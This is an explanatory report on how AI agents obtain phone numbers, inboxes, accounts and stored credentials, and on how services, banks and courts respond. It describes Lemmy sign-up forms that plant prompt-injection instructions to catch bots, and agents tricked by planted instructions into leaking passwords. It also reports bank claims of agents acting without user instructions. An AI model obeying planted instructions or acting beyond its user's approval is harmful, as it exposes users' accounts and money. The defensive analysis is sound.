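Before sending a code, the service should also check for warning signs such as a recent SIM change. NIST does not consider any manually entered code resistant to phishing, because the code isn't tied to a particular login session. An impostor who obtains it can enter it on the real site.

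NIST has softened its position on internet-based (VoIP) numbers. In a 2016 draft quoted by SecurityWeek, NIST described texted codes as "deprecated" and told services to verify that a number belonged to a mobile network, not a VoIP service. Revision 4 removes the ban on VoIP numbers, according to NIST's *Change Log*.

That doesn't amount to approval of numbers for agents. The guidelines still require a physical device that identifies itself by a cryptographic key, a SIM or equivalent secret, or its connection to a wired phone line. An inbox that anyone with an API key can open from anywhere doesn't easily meet that requirement. A SIM in the provider's equipment comes closer, but the provider has the device and the agent still reads the texts through an API.

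NIST's guidelines rule out sending a second factor by email, because a password alone may be enough to open an inbox and attackers can intercept or reroute messages. Services may still email a code to confirm an address or recover an account. An agent's inbox can therefore help it sign up at a service that follows the guidelines, but can't supply its second factor.

Such a service has to offer an alternative to texts, so an agent may not need a phone number to log in. Depending on the service, the alternative might be a cryptographic key or an app that generates codes. The operator should generally choose it over texts, partly because the agent then doesn't depend on a rented number. But if the operator stores the app's secret next to the password, a thief who breaks in still gets both.

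### Carriers' replacement for texted codes

Mobile carriers are now introducing a check that uses the SIM directly and sends no code. Vodafone's *Number Verification 2*, the carrier's documentation for developers, describes how it works on Android:

1. An app asks the phone to confirm its number, and a consent screen appears.
2. If the person agrees, the SIM authenticates itself to the carrier, and the phone receives a temporary token. The token works once and expires after five minutes.
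3. The app sends the token to the service's server, which exchanges it with the carrier for permission to make the check.
4. The carrier tells the service the phone's number, or confirms whether it matches the number the customer gave.

Because nobody reads or types a code, a fake website can't trick anyone into handing one over. Earlier silent checks needed an active mobile data connection, which Singh and colleagues report reduced coverage by about 50%, depending on the country. The newer version also works over Wi-Fi. *Phone number verification breaks barriers* (2026), from Google's app development platform Firebase, says it works even in airplane mode if the phone has an internet connection.

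The rollout gathered pace during 2026:

- In March, Google opened its version to public testing on four networks, in Finland, Germany, Indonesia and Malaysia. Orange's *Developers : meet the new gold standard of auth* (2026) announced the full release in May, with Orange's French network among those supported.
- In July, Vodafone launched its own service in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. The same month, Aduna (2026), a joint venture of Ericsson and twelve carriers, announced a US service with AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. TelecomTV's *US telcos unite around Aduna anti-fraud breakthrough* notes that earlier systems often struggled with Wi-Fi and certain devices. Aduna says that its system works across all major operating systems and network types.
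- In August, as Lagonsin (2026), in *Infobip launches SIM-based number verification for operators*, reports, the messaging company Infobip began to offer carriers and businesses a similar product.
- By October, Google had added ten more networks. Firerun's *Firebase Phone Number Verification Adds 10 Carriers, Six on Vodafone* (2026) gives prices of about 3 to 11 cents per successful check and points out that Google's version doesn't cover the US.

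Companies have a commercial reason to switch as well as a security one. *The Dawn of a New Era for Authentication*, an article by Vigue for the mobile operators' association GSMA, cites figures from Meta for an earlier version of the check. Between 80% and 95% of attempts succeeded, compared with 60% to 75% for texted codes in the best markets. Some regulators are also pushing companies to switch. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates told financial institutions to stop using texted and emailed codes by 31 March 2026.

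Texted codes will not disappear soon. Vigue counts 86 operator groups, with 80% of the world's mobile connections, as "aligned" with the industry's framework for services such as SIM checks, but they may not all offer them. Some carriers lack the necessary servers, and some phones' operating systems don't support the checks. Vigue expects SMS to remain a fallback, especially in emerging markets and for people without smartphones. Even on Meta's ambitious timetable, SIM checks won't largely replace texted codes until at least the second half of 2027.

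An agent with a virtual number can't pass the new check, because it has no SIM to authenticate and no phone on which to show the consent screen. A SIM in a provider's equipment doesn't help, because the check applies to the phone the customer is using, and the agent is running elsewhere. The product is partly meant to keep automated customers out, and Aduna promotes it as a defence against "fraudulent sign-ups and automated abuse of developer platforms". The agent's number will still be useful at services that accept texted codes as a fallback, if they also accept that type of number.

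If a service stops using texts, a person may have to complete the check. If the airline allows agents to use its accounts, Ruth could sign up on her own phone and then let the assistant take over. The airline would have a real subscriber's number on file, which would make it clearer who is responsible for the account. But the account would depend on her personal phone, and the assistant would have to wait for her whenever the airline repeated the check.

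The SIM check also proves less than its sellers suggest. It confirms that a number, a SIM and a device belong together, so someone who picks up Ruth's unlocked phone could pass it. Aduna, however, says that it confirms "users are who they say they are".

### When the agent sends texts or makes calls

Many agents' numbers can also send texts and make calls, which brings further rules. US carriers require businesses to register before they send texts through software from ordinary ten-digit numbers. The business identifies itself, describes the messages it plans to send and explains how recipients agreed to receive them. Toll-free numbers have a separate verification process. Carriers can block texts from unregistered senders. These are industry rules, not federal law, and they apply to sending, so an operator whose agent only receives codes doesn't have to register.

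Y Combinator's profile of AgentPhone advertises numbers with "no compliance headaches". An operator should still ask whether the registration is in its own name or the provider's, and whether it covers the messages the agent will send. For example, an agent registered to send appointment reminders shouldn't send advertisements for holidays.

The main US restriction on calls concerns artificial voices. AgentCall charges $0.20 a minute for calls that an AI handles entirely, following the operator's instructions. In Fox's example, the AI calls to book a dentist's appointment for Tuesday afternoon. The call is limited to ten minutes, so it would cost at most $2. The operator can read a transcript afterwards.

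The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Callers who use them therefore need prior consent from the person they call, unless an exemption applies, and for telemarketing that consent must be in writing. According to Inside Global Tech's legal analysis, *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024), the rule also applies when a live agent controls an artificial voice to make it seem that they are speaking. JD Supra, a legal news site, adds that AI that imitates a live conversation isn't exempt, though the ruling doesn't ban AI calls outright.

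The Act and the FCC's rules cover informational calls and text messages to consumers as well as marketing, according to *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A reminder from Ruth's assistant to a colleague's mobile could therefore need consent if it uses an AI voice. The consent requirement applies to whoever starts the call, so it doesn't apply to an agent that only answers incoming calls.

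The dentist's appointment is less clear-cut. The Act's limits on artificial voices mainly protect mobile and home lines, so they probably don't cover a call to a clinic's ordinary business landline. But many small businesses use mobile numbers, and a caller can't recognize these from the digits. The operator can check with the same kind of line-type lookup that airlines use to screen sign-ups. If the number is a mobile, the operator should have consent before the agent calls, or let a person make the call.

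## Opening accounts: which services admit agents and which block them

Even with a phone number and an inbox, Ruth's assistant may fail to get an account with the regional airline. Sign-up forms and login pages run several other checks, which are mostly meant to stop people who open accounts in bulk but can also block an honest agent buying one ticket.

### What a service checks and why

| Check | What the service looks at | What the check is for |
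|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Whether the customer has accepted the rules | Gives the service grounds to close an account or sue |
| Puzzle (CAPTCHA) | Whether the visitor can do a task that is easy for people and awkward for simple programs | Makes automated sign-up slower and more expensive |
| Network address | Whether the connection comes from a home, a phone network or a data centre, and whether abuse has come from it before | Filters out traffic from rented servers and known spammers |
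| Account age | How long ago the customer signed up | Makes throwaway accounts less useful and gives moderators time to notice them |
| Phone number | Whether the customer can receive a code, and on what type of number | Limits accounts per person and provides a recovery channel |
| Payment | Whether a card works and the money arrives | Gets the service paid and exposes stolen cards |
| Identity documents | A passport, driving licence or company registration | Establishes who is legally responsible for the account |

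Puzzles, address checks and waiting periods, like limits on phone numbers, make it slower and more expensive to open accounts in bulk, but they don't identify anyone. Identity documents establish who the customer is, but they are costly to check and many customers dislike handing them over, so most websites never ask for them. Laws against money laundering require banks to ask.

At login, a service may also compare the attempt with earlier ones. If Ruth always signs in from the same laptop and someone then enters her password from a rented server in another country, the service has good reason to suspect a thief. An agent that runs in a data centre and uses her login looks much the same to the service.

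Terms of use matter mainly after an account is open, because having to tick a box to accept them doesn't stop anyone from signing up. Some now mention agents. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its website. An agent that follows those terms can look up prices but can't log in and buy anything.

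### Two agents describe what stopped them

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the computer security writer Schneier (2026) reproduced two emails from senders that described themselves as autonomous AI agents. He called the emails "vaguely coherent" but didn't confirm any of the senders' claims in his post.

The first agent wrote that it had received a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75, and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. Its rules were not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. It reported that identity verification stopped it zero times in twenty hours because something else always stopped it first:

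- **Puzzles** blocked it at Substack, at four servers of the social network Mastodon and at most servers of Lemmy, a discussion network.
- **Address reputation** blocked it at GitHub and Hacker News, which it said refused its data-centre address. Hacker News had let it register but then hid its posts from other readers.
- **Account age** cost it a post on lemmy.world, which deleted the post because the account was less than seven days old.
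- **Payment delays** ruled out Stripe, PayPal, Gumroad, Upwork and Fiverr, where the money would have arrived too late.
- **Computing power** was the problem at Reddit, whose sign-up page needed more memory than the agent's small server could spare.

The agent never reached an identity check, so the zero doesn't measure how well such checks work. Two of the obstacles came from the deadline. An employer that opens an account for an agent can usually wait a week for the account to mature and two days for a payment to settle, but puzzles and address checks would still be a problem.

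The agent complained mainly that bots have no way to ask for a label. It said it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted, but sites refused declared and undeclared bots alike, which it thought rewarded concealment. The agent hadn't run a controlled comparison, and its declaration often couldn't have made a difference, because an address filter rejects visitors before anyone reads what they have written. But this supports the complaint, since the agent had no way to declare itself to the filter.

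The second agent had surveyed the sign-up forms of Lemmy's independently run servers, called instances. It contacted 497, of which 477 responded and 257 required a written application. Eight of those forms contained an instruction aimed at bots. The largest of the eight instances, lemmy.ml, has 58,455 users. Its form instructs bots to ignore the rest of the form and answer a simple sum. A model that answers the sum can be identified as a bot, because people skip that line. Another form uses invisible characters for its instruction.

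Eight instances, or 3.1% of those that require an application, have such a trap in their form. But one of them, lemmy.ml, is so big that the eight together have about 13% of the users the agent counted (67,110 of 530,509). The agent admitted that only three of the eight traps ask for something a script can check, and that they catch only naive models. It said it hadn't applied to any of the instances.

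These sign-up forms use prompt injection as a filter. An agent that follows the injected instructions may also follow instructions that a stranger puts in a hotel review, so its operator shouldn't give it a password yet.

### Grok Bot opens accounts with its own inbox

*验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (roughly, "Verification codes can't stop personal agents any more"; 字母榜, 2026), a Chinese technology column, reports one user's trial from October 2026. The user told Grok Bot, a personal agent from one of Elon Musk's companies, to register with three AI services using its own inbox.

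- **Perplexity:** the registration succeeded.
- **Claude:** the confirmation email contained only a login button, and Grok Bot couldn't get the link behind it.
- **ChatGPT:** the registration succeeded, but the account stopped working within half an hour. The user didn't learn why.

Three attempts by one user can't show which services accept agents. Nothing suggests that Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused the bot, and the failure may have come from how Grok Bot reads email. The ChatGPT result is more worrying for operators because it shows that a service can accept a sign-up and close the account soon afterwards. If the airline closed her assistant's account this way, Ruth would want to find out before the assistant bought a ticket.

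Companies that make agents also differ over whether their agents should handle login codes. On 8 November, according to 字母榜, OpenAI announced that its agent Dot could use codes sent to a mailbox the user had connected. The user can allow this once or every time. Dot may still need its user to deal with texted codes and complicated puzzles. Meta launched its assistant Muse in September with an email connector that filtered out one-time codes, password-reset links and login links so that Muse couldn't use them to enter the user's other accounts.

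### Google suspends an account by mistake

Automated checks continue long after sign-up. In November 2026, programmer Noah Dunnagan wrote on X that Google had disabled an account he had opened a few years earlier. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) reports that Google's stated reason was that a bot had created or used the account along with several others. Dunnagan wondered whether his use of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, was the cause.

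Google restored the account and called the suspension a mistake. It said its systems had detected unusual signals that can indicate a hijacked account or other abuse, and that the suspension was unrelated to Antigravity, Gemini or its other AI services. *Google is expanding SMS verification to prevent automated account bans* (Dent, 2026) also reports Google's position that AI use played no part. Some users on X doubted that this explanation was complete, but they had no evidence that AI use was the cause.

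Google now lets more people use a texted code to recover a wrongly suspended account without going through support staff. This should help people with ordinary phones, but it may help an agent's operator less, because the operator must still have the agent's number and Google must accept that type of number. An operator that runs several agents, each with its own Google account, would also closely fit the description in Dunnagan's notice. Such an operator should keep its own copy of anything important, since Google may delete an account that has been disabled for a year.

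### Banks and their customers' agents

The biggest dispute so far concerns bank accounts. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported, largely from unnamed sources, that major US banks were finding unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks most banks' rules even if the customer is happy with the result. Some banks had also tracked agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act without instructions from the user.

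Many of the banks can't tell who or what is logging in. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to distinguish one agent from another, or a permitted agent from one that has broken in. Borrowed logins make this difficult because the bank receives the correct password in every case.

Several banks have therefore restricted outside agents:

| Bank | Restriction | What the bank has said |
|---|---|---|
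| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents can't move money or pay bills | "Rogue agents" could number in the thousands, and the bank is building its own protective tools |
| Citi | Outside agents can't log in to accounts or carry out transactions | The policy protects customers' accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Limited access to customers' deposits | A person should approve money leaving an account, and liability is unsettled |
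| Morgan Stanley | Has begun to block outside agents, according to Axios's sources | It has not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms" |
| Wells Fargo | Restricted or blocked | No specific public explanation in these reports |

*Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports the JPMorgan restriction, and *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) provides most of the detail on Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan's reasons. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) adds Wells Fargo to the list. Morgan Stanley's denial is narrower than it might seem, because a bank can block agents before any has misbehaved and may not regard an agent that a customer let in as "rogue".

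Most banks are settling on read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes the large banks as all adopting this limit within a week. Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken this kind of access. Citi customers can grant it through certain "open banking" providers, companies that pass account data to other apps with the customer's permission. The agent gets the data without using the customer's login, much as Ruth's assistant gets access to her calendar through OAuth permissions.

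Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller banks admit agents while the largest block them, so a customer's choice of bank now affects what an agent can do.

#### Who pays for a wrong transfer

Banks have a serious reason for caution because liability for agents' transactions is unsettled. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act normally limits what customers lose to unauthorised transactions, but the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that this protection may not apply when agents are involved. The law generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave a card or login to the person who made it, a rule lawmakers wrote with relatives and friends in mind. If Ruth gave an agent her password and it sent $3,000 to the wrong account, the bank could argue that she had authorised the transfer, and she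 could argue that she had never approved that payment. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial-services lawyers expect litigation.

Banks also have money at stake. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could automatically move households' idle cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. US lenders have also raised the possibility of such outflows with regulators.

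The banks' security worries may still be sincere. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, and officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an agent and who is liable for its mistakes. But because banks also have an interest in keeping cheap deposits, it is worth watching how long the restrictions last. A bank that says it is waiting for better identification and clearer liability rules should be willing to specify what would be good enough.

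### Where Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity stands

Amazon's case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent that the court calls the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon throughout.

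Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it didn't authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's summary, says Perplexity declined to include a label in the browser's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. The case then went as follows:

- **November 2025:** Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.
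- **9 March 2026:** A district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts during the lawsuit.
- **4 August:** The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction and returned the case to the district court.
- **August:** Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports.
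- **10 September:** The appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Perplexity can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for its users, but it hasn't won the lawsuit. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the claims behind the injunction.

The court's decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation, which the court took to mean a person. It held that the Assistant is a tool and that the person using it is Perplexity's customer. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the California claim failed for the same reason, because the relevant part of that law also applies only to a person who causes unauthorised access.

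The ruling gives less protection to an agent that runs on its provider's servers. If Ruth's assistant contacted Amazon from there, the provider could no longer say that only her browser had done so. Ropes & Gray warns that such a design might change the result, and the court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

Amazon can still enforce its terms of use as a contract, as LinkedIn did against the data company hiQ. The company had persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn pages was not unauthorised access under the CFAA, but the district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting the data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. An operator that invents a person to be its agent's "owner" runs a similar risk, even if anti-hacking claims fail.

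### The right to delegate and the right to refuse

Perplexity argues that "users have the right to choose their own AI" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It compared the Assistant to the browser feature that can already fill in Ruth's address and card details. The argument has some force, because if Ruth may look through forty pages of suitcases herself, it isn't obvious why Amazon should decide which software helps her do it. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, adds that large companies often use the CFAA to intimidate the makers of useful tools. The appeals court worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make the users themselves criminals, and said that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

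Amazon replied publicly that companies buying things for customers should do so openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. It gave the examples of food delivery apps ordering from restaurants and online travel agencies booking with airlines. It also said that Comet made shopping and customer service worse. A shop does have to handle the returns and complaints when an agent orders the wrong suitcase, and it can't design sensible safeguards for visitors it can't recognise.

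The comparison with travel agencies is imperfect, because an agency sells to many customers under its own name, while the Assistant works inside one customer's browser. Amazon also has its own reasons to prefer human visitors. SiliconANGLE notes that fewer people viewing products could reduce advertising revenue, and that Amazon has its own shopping bots.

Users have a strong case for delegating tasks to agents but a weak one for hiding it, because Ruth's right to have help doesn't require the helper to pretend to be her. But under Amazon's current terms, an agent that identifies itself still can't use her account, so there is no benefit to disclosure. Services would have a stronger case for requiring disclosure if they gave agents some access in return, at least for tasks where a mistake harms only the user and is easy to undo. Money transfers can be hard to reverse, and the bank may have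 to pay for mistakes, so it is reasonable to require a person to approve each transfer until someone settles who is liable.

Congress may eventually make some of these distinctions in law. According to OvationCXM, a software vendor, a US bill called the AI AGENT Act of 2026 would define a "custodial user agent" as an AI system that a person or business has explicitly authorised to represent them. Companies that provide such agents would have to act in the user's best interest and keep real-time logs.

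### Signed requests

The label that Amazon wanted from Perplexity is called a user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or other program gives its name. It is easy to add but proves little, because any program can send any name. *Web Bot Auth*, a technical scheme under development at the IETF since 2025, replaces the bare name with a digital signature:

1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
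2. Each time the agent requests a page, its software signs parts of the request with the private key, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. It also states where to find the public key.
3. The site, or a security company working for it, uses the public key to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site knows which company's key signed the request, and decides whether to admit the agent, limit what it can do or turn it away.

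An impostor can copy the company's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The signature covers the site's name and soon expires, so a copied one is of little use on another site or later. Because the signature comes with the request, a filter can read it before deciding whether to block the visitor.

The first companies to accept these signatures were mostly ones that filter traffic for other websites. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began to recognise signed agents in 2025, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Akamai and Amazon's cloud business added support to their own filters later that year. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signatures to help shops recognise shopping agents. Sites behind these filters can still refuse agents, so the airline could confirm that a signature is valid and still refuse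 to open an account.

### What a signature leaves unproved

A signed request answers only some of the questions a bank would ask about an agent in a customer's account:

| Question | Does a valid signature answer it? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Which company runs the agent? | It identifies the company's web domain | A check of who owns the domain |
| Which of the company's agents is this? | Only if each agent has its own key or name | A separate identifier for each agent |
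| Did the customer allow the agent in? | No | Delegated access that the customer approved |
| Did the customer approve this payment? | No | A prompt on the customer's phone, or a signed instruction with a limit |
| Is the agent obeying a planted instruction? | No | Spending limits, and monitoring for unusual actions |
| Is a visitor without a signature human? | No | No reliable general test |

The last row matters most for the banks' current problem. Cooperative agents can identify themselves with signatures, but an agent that doesn't sign still looks like a person with the right password. A bank could refuse every unsigned visitor that seems automated, but it would have to rely on the same imperfect signals to spot automation, so it would sometimes lock out customers, as Google did with Dunnagan.

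Proposals known as *know your agent* are meant to answer more of these questions. The name comes from "know your customer", the identity checks banks must run on people and companies. Gorelov argues in *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'* that banks urgently need new rules for verifying agents, so that they can admit them in a controlled way. In principle, such a scheme would link an agent to a responsible person or company and to a record of what it may do.

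Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for logins, described one version to Daly. A customer would keep a digital passport or driving licence on a phone. The agent could then show that a verified person had authorised it to do particular things within set limits, and the bank could check and audit that authorisation. Shikiar thinks banks are right to limit agents or keep them out until such credentials exist.

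Digital identity wallets and licences won't be available everywhere soon. The European Union requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and banks and large platforms to accept it by 2027, but the European Commission doubts that every country will meet the deadlines. In the US, the availability of digital licences varies by state, and Shikiar says most people don't know what to do with them. Banks and data companies are also working on the problem. The Financial Data Exchange, a standards body whose technical rules cover connections to more than 114 million customer accounts, has started an initiative on agents that handle financial data, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Turn Open Banking Into an Accountability Test*.

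Verifying an agent's owner makes it easier to work out who should answer for a mistake, but it doesn't make the mistake less likely. A verified agent can still pay a malicious invoice. Know-your-agent schemes could also require too much information. The airline has good reason to know which company will pay for a ticket, but it rarely needs a copy of Ruth's passport to show a fare. A sensible scheme would let the agent prove only what each task requires.

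### Asking the airline for an account

For now, an operator who wants an account for an agent has to deal with each service separately. Ruth's employer could proceed like this with the airline:

1. Search the terms for rules on automated access, shared accounts and business customers. A ban on "bots" may date from before AI agents, but it still applies until the airline says otherwise.
2. If the terms are unclear, ask the airline in writing whether a company may hold an account that an AI agent uses.
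3. Register under the company's real name, give a contact who answers messages, and say that an agent will use the account wherever the form allows it.
4. Have an employee complete any step that asks for confirmation that a human is present. If the terms forbid agents from using the account afterwards, this step doesn't make it acceptable.
5. Start with a refundable booking, in case the airline closes the account in the first few days.
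6. If the airline refuses, don't try again with another number or network address.

This is slow for a single ticket, which Ruth could book herself in ten minutes. It makes more sense for an airline her company uses every week, or a supplier whose orders the agent will handle for years.

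## Storing credentials so that the agent can use them without seeing them

Suppose the airline lets Ruth's assistant have its own account. The assistant will need the password every time it logs in. Ruth could quickly paste it into the assistant's instructions, but the password would then spread to places she can't check.

### Where a pasted password ends up

A model works from a single text called its *context*, which contains its instructions, the conversation and whatever the agent has read so far. The agent's software usually sends this text to the model again at every step, so if a password is in the context from the start of a sixty-step booking, the software sends it sixty times.

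Once an agent has seen a password, copies of it collect in other places. Developers often log the model's inputs and outputs to trace errors, and those logs then contain the password. An agent that keeps notes between tasks may also write the password into its memory. 1Password (2026), which makes a password manager, warns that a copy saved "for the next time" can be stored where the person no longer controls it.

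The agent might also reveal the password by including it in a message to another agent, typing it into the wrong form or following a planted instruction to send it. Cursor's user guide *Work with Grok Bot* says users can share a Bot's description and saved routines through a public link, and advises them to remove any API keys first. Agents that write code create a similar risk. *Zero trust for agentic systems*, by HashiCorp, which sells software for storing secrets, gives the hypothetical example of a junior developer who asks Claude to write a small weather tool. The developer tests it and uploads the code to GitHub without noticing that one file contains an API key.

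Telling the agent never to reveal the password may make it more careful, but the logs still contain the password, and nobody can be sure that the agent will obey. Once Ruth has pasted the password, the only reliable remedy is to change it.

### How a credential broker works

A *credential broker* avoids these copies by storing the password and filling it in itself. 1Password announced one for personal agents, 1Password for Agents, on 22 October 2026. *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) lists Grok Bot and Meta's Muse as the first agents to work with it. OpenAI's *dots*, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between chats, have been able to use saved logins since 2 December.

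If Ruth's assistant supported the service, a login would go like this:

1. The assistant reaches the airline's sign-in form and asks 1Password for the login. It proves its identity with a digital key of its own.
2. Ruth sees which login the assistant wants and why.
3. She approves or refuses on her own device. If several saved logins match, she picks one.
4. 1Password fills the password or one-time code directly into the form.
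5. When the airline accepts the login, 1Password removes the credential so that the assistant can't read or reuse it. The assistant then continues with the booking.

The assistant's key lets 1Password distinguish the assistant from other software that might ask for Ruth's passwords. The key doesn't open the vault, so a thief who copied it could only make requests. Ruth approves requests on her own device because an intruder who controlled the assistant's browser could click "approve" in that browser. She should still be sceptical of the reason the assistant gives for a request, since an assistant following a planted instruction can give a plausible one.

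"Without seeing" means that the model doesn't see the password. The password still passes through OpenAI's computers, because a dot's browser runs on them. Users can also type a login into a secure form. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the login then goes straight to the remote browser, where the model can't see it and ChatGPT doesn't store it. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request and the page for signs of phishing. Ruth has to trust OpenAI's software to work as described, but she no longer has to worry about the password turning up in the agent's notes.

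A broker is also useful for accounts that the agent opens itself. 1Password saves the details of a new account in the person's vault, so they can still log in after the agent is gone. 1Password's new service is for individual and family customers, and an employer would need a business product that does the same.

Brokers can hold OAuth tokens as well as passwords. When a user connects Gmail to Grok Bot, Cursor keeps the token on its own servers. The Bot can search the mailbox through those servers, but it never receives the token.

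### What the agent can do after it signs in

After the login, the airline recognises the browser by a *session cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every request. Ruth may have approved the login so that the assistant could check a departure time, but the assistant can now cancel the flight too. 1Password acknowledges that an agent may be able to see information and take actions in the account, and recommends considering both the task and the account before approving a login.

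The session can also outlast the task. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) points out that the user approves only the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Depending on the site, one approval could cover everything the dot does there for weeks.

The cookie is also a credential, and the broker doesn't protect it. Someone who copies it can often use the account from another computer without a password or code. Grok Bot needs particular care because all of a user's Bots share one cloud computer and its browser sessions. If Ruth had one Bot for travel and another for reading strangers' messages, the second could use the airline account that the first had signed in to. Deleting the travel Bot could leave its sign-ins on the computer. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into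 dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, which should keep one dot's sessions away from another's.

Other controls must protect against misuse after login. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate agent called the Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user when necessary. Muse also checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. For payments, Muse can use Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which creates a card number that works only once. Hiding a password only limits what the agent can see, while a single-use card number also stops the agent from using it for a second purchase.

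Ruth can do something similar by hand. She can restrict which sites the assistant may open, sign it out after each sensitive task and delete its cookies. The next login is slower because she has to approve it again, but an intruder who takes over the assistant overnight won't find it signed in to her airline account.

### How dots, Grok Bot and Muse handle emailed codes

Many services email a one-time code to confirm a login. Until recently, consumer agents mostly relied on the user to enter these codes. OpenAI had users of the earlier ChatGPT agent take control of the agent's browser to log in, and captured no screenshots while they did. As late as early September, Cursor's *Get started with Grok Bot* told users to enter passwords and two-factor codes themselves.

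Grok Bot can now read an emailed code from a connected Gmail or Outlook account, or from its own inbox. 字母榜 reports that in late September a user gave a dot access to his email for a travel task, but had to enter the login code himself because the dot didn't fetch it. OpenAI fixed this later than Grok Bot did, in a November update that lets the user allow codes once or always.

At launch, Muse's email connector filtered out login codes and password reset links. Muse now also works with 1Password, which can fill in usernames, passwords and one-time codes without showing them to the agent. This is a better way to automate a login than giving the agent access to the mailbox, because 1Password supplies only the code for the account in question. It works for codes that 1Password can generate itself, but not for codes that a service will only send by email.

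| Agent | How it gets a password | How it handles an emailed code | Where the sign-in remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | A secure form, or a saved login that the user approves | Reads it from a connected mailbox if the user allows this once or always | On that dot's own computer |
| Grok Bot | Its built-in vault, then a connected password manager, then a secure form | Reads it from a connected mailbox or its own inbox | On a computer that all the user's Bots share |
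| Muse | Secure storage that it can't read, or 1Password | At launch, Meta filtered it out | On a computer dedicated to that user's Muse |

Letting an agent read login codes from a mailbox is convenient, but it also gives the agent access to the bills, work messages and password reset links there. Meta's filter showed that a company can separate these. A company could let the agent read login codes but remove reset links, which the agent rarely needs and an intruder could use to change the password.

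### Whether "always allow" should cover one site or all of them

When OpenAI announced the change, one user asked whether "always allow" could be limited to a single site and account. Such a limit matters because an inbox usually receives codes from far more services than the agent needs.

Suppose forty services send login codes to Ruth's mailbox, and her assistant logs in to five of them once a week. If it asked every time, she would approve 260 logins a year. If she could choose "always" for each site, she would only need to give five approvals. A single "always" for the whole mailbox would save her another four clicks, but it would also give the assistant access to the codes for thirty-five accounts it never uses, possibly including her bank account.

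Permission for each site is the better default because it avoids most of the interruptions, and so most of the reflexive approvals. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse's permissions can be limited to a particular task, service, transaction or period, so such limits are practical in a consumer product. A time limit is especially useful for a trip. Ruth could allow airline logins until she returns from Lisbon, and the permission would then expire automatically.

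Even a site-specific "always" is too broad for a few accounts. Ruth should approve every login to her bank and to the email account that can reset her other passwords. A general permission does less harm if the assistant has its own inbox, because the codes that arrive there are only for the assistant's own accounts.

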